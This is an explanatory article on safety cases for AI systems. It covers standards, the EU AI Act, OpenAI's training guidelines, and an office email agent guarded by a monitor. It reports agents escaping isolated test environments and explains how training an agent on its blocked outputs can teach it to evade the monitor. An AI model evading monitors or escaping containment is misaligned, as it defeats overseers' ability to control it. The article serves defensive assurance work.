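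One of the agency's rules for AI tools would be useful well beyond aviation. If something else fully and independently verifies a tool's output, the tool may not need qualification, the formal process of showing it can be trusted. If people rely on the output without that check, developers should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. By this rule, a model that drafts a plan for a sound verifier to check needs much less scrutiny than the file classifier, whose labels nobody checks.

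Most of this is not yet binding. EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and published the proposed third issue of its guidance in June 2026.

The car industry's counterpart is ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024. A PAS (publicly available specification) is quicker to produce and more provisional than a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 builds on ISO 26262 and on ISO 21448, which covers harm that occurs without a malfunction, such as when a working camera misses a pedestrian in fog. Developers derive safety requirements for the learned component, specify and check its data, test it, and plan how to monitor it on the road. They also have to argue in writing that the remaining risk is not unreasonable. An integrity level alone is not enough, because a neural network can fail without containing anything an engineer would call a fault.

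### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, almost the same definition as the US military's. The Act doesn't specify how to combine the two, so a company could use a risk priority number (RPN), a matrix or a calculated probability.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to manage risk throughout the system's life. They must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. They must also test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set beforehand. Of these requirements, testing comes closest to a statistical bound, but the Act lets the provider choose the thresholds.

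Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must state the system's accuracy in its instructions. The system must withstand errors and attacks, such as poisoned training data or inputs designed to fool the model. Possible measures include backup and fail-safe plans.

The Act therefore requires a documented process and test results. A provider may use scores and proofs as part of them, but the Act does not require either.

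According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, the 2026 amendment postponed these high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and the later one is for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Aviation law covers aircraft separately, and EASA wrote its proposed specifications in response to the same part of the Act.

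An agent that emails floor plans to vendors would probably not count as high-risk. If the company also used it to sort job applications, that use would count as high-risk.

### From evidence to an argument

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a similar definition but includes training as well as deployment, since a capable model might do harm before its developer releases it.

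A safety case starts with a claim about the whole system. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) gives a general version, which is that the system will achieve its intended outcomes within its defined scope, without unacceptable risks, throughout its life. An agent that refuses every task would not satisfy this claim, because it would not achieve the intended outcomes. The safety case then breaks the claim into smaller claims until each one is supported by evidence.

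The weak points in a safety case are often the steps from one claim to the next. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) recommend that each step be deductive, so that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. "The classifier labelled every test file correctly, so it will label the company's files correctly" is not deductive. It needs another premise, that the company's files resemble the test files, and the company must find evidence for that too. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that their approach can require more evidence, but argue that greater rigour can support innovation instead of slowing it down.

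The later paper *Assurance of AI Systems from a Dependability Perspective* (2024) applies these ideas to AI. Traditional assurance requires a nearly complete understanding of how critical components behave, which the paper considers infeasible for machine learning. Its "dependability" perspective therefore tries to minimise the trust placed in the learned component. Several layers of simpler systems guard that component, and engineers verify as many of these guards as possible by conventional means. The alternative "trustworthy" perspective tries to assure the learned component itself.

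Their difficulty is that guards often need machine learning too. A program that stops a self-driving car from hitting pedestrians has to recognise pedestrians, and the office monitor depends on the classifier to recognise confidential files. They suggest using diverse components and limiting each one to narrow conditions, and conclude that many systems need some of both perspectives. Guards can do more for the office than for a car, because the office may be able to replace the classifier with a folder of files that staff have cleared, while a road can't be checked in advance in the same way.

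### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. OpenAI's *Safety Systems* page describes the document as initial guidelines covering technical safeguards, operational practices and incident investigations. The guidelines apply to reinforcement learning, not to deployment.

The guidelines do not require a completed safety case for every training run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI treats safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

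The recommended safeguards include cleaning up training data, testing the isolated environments where models train, and keeping records that nobody can alter. A live monitor should be able to alert a person and pause a run automatically. Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the guidelines call for written dissents and for approval by senior leaders, including the head of safety.

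Mowshowitz calls the guidelines a good list to aim for but doubts that they would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. He worries about relying on a list of remaining risks. He would also count any attempt at a harmful action as an incident, even when a safeguard stops it. This seems right, because if the office counts only leaked files, an agent that tries to send the budget every day looks as safe as one that never tries, until the monitor misses an email.

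OpenAI's position had become firmer by November. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company says it has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and from there to the public. It also has its strongest models try to break out of the isolated environments. The reviews are largely internal, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so outsiders cannot yet judge how closely these safety cases resemble those in aviation.

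### A safety case for the office agent

The office's safety case could begin with the claim that when the agent answers requests for quotes from vendors under contract, it does the work and rarely sends them confidential text. Management should set a number for "rarely" before it sees the test results.

The failure mode worksheet helps the team choose which hazards the argument must cover. The mislabelled budget (severity 9) and the incomplete redaction (severity 8) clearly belong in it. The scores have no further role in the argument. An RPN of 288 can justify spending a month on the classifier, but the team can't use it to calculate the leak rate.

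| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Check during use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team has found the ways a file can leak | Worksheet and analysis of control loops | The list is complete | Staff investigate any leak or blocked email that fits no entry |
| No email breaks the redaction rule | Proof that covers every sequence of tool calls | Every route out passes through the monitor | The monitor compares its log with the mail server's |
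| The classifier misses fewer than 0.1% of confidential files | 3,000 confidential test files, no misses | New files resemble the test files | Staff read a weekly sample, and the monitor watches for changes in the mix of files |
| Redaction fails for fewer than 0.1% of confidential files | 3,000 test redactions, no failures | Nobody writes files to defeat the tool | The monitor sends files with text from outsiders to an employee |

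The redaction rule must also cover summaries of confidential files. The monitor enforces this rule on every call and checks the assumptions where it can. If the mail server's log lists 212 outside emails and the monitor approved 211, one email bypassed the monitor. The monitor should then stop all sending and save new emails as drafts, which is the least harmful fallback here. This comparison is worth making even if engineers designed the isolation carefully. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic reached real organisations' systems from tests that were meant to be isolated, as Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* and other reports describe.

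If all the assumptions hold, confidential text can get out only through a wrong label or a failed redaction. Suppose each task involves at most one confidential file. The chance of a leak is then at most the sum of the two error rates:

$$0.1\% + 0.1\% = 0.2\%$$

This addition is valid whether or not the errors are related. Each bound has 95% confidence, so both hold with at least 90% confidence.

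With 500 such tasks a month, the bound allows an average of one leak a month. Management would probably reject that, and rightly. The team could test ten times as many files, but it would take less work to check whether the agent needs access to the budget. A vendor needs only the floor plan and the delivery schedule to prepare a quote. If the company moves its finance files to a drive that the agent can't read, and only 25 tasks a month still involve a confidential file, the same test results allow an average of one leak in 20 months.

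### When the agent and the monitor fail together

The safety case becomes harder to defend if it multiplies error rates instead of adding them. Suppose the agent proposes to send confidential text in 1% of runs, and the monitor would fail to recognise such text in 2% of runs. If the two failures are independent, a leak happens in

$$0.01 \times 0.02 = 0.0002$$

or 0.02% of runs, which is 2 in 10,000. If the monitor's misses coincide with the agent's mistakes, every proposed leak gets through, and the rate is 1%, or 100 in 10,000. Without knowing how the failures are related, the company can claim only the smaller of the two error rates.

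Even a weak relationship matters. If $a$ and $b$ are the two error rates and $\rho$ is the correlation between the failures, the leak rate is

$$ab + \rho\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}$$

With a correlation of just 0.1, this is 0.16%, eight times the figure for independent failures.

The agent's and monitor's errors can be correlated even if neither component affects the other, because some inputs are hard for both. Suppose 2% of runs involve scanned documents. In those runs, the agent proposes a leak 40% of the time and the monitor would miss a leak 80% of the time. Both do much better on typed documents, so their overall error rates are still 1% and 2%. The leak rate from scans alone is $0.02 \times 0.4 \times 0.8$, or 0.64%.

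Separate development teams do not guarantee independence either. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programs written separately to the same specification and ran a million tests on them. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. ISO 26262 allows engineers to divide a level D requirement between two components built to level B, but only if they can show the two are sufficiently independent. An agent and a monitor built on the same language model would have trouble meeting that condition.

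Training can also destroy independence that existed at first. Suppose developers retrain the agent on its blocked emails until it no longer proposes anything the monitor catches. Proposed leaks might fall from 1% of runs to 0.02%, but the remaining ones are those the monitor misses. The company's log would show no new blocked leaks, but just as many leaks would get through as before. OpenAI addresses a similar danger with a guideline that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning during training, The Indian Express reports. The guideline is meant to keep the model from learning to evade the monitors that read its reasoning.

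Assuming independence saves a lot of testing. About 300 runs without a proposed leak would support the 1% figure for the agent, and about 150 planted leaks, all caught, would support the 2% figure for the monitor. Showing a leak rate of 0.02% by testing the agent and monitor together would take about 15,000 runs without a leak. If the company can run only those 450 tests, and can't show that the planted leaks resemble the ones its agent would propose, the lowest leak rate it can defend is 1%.
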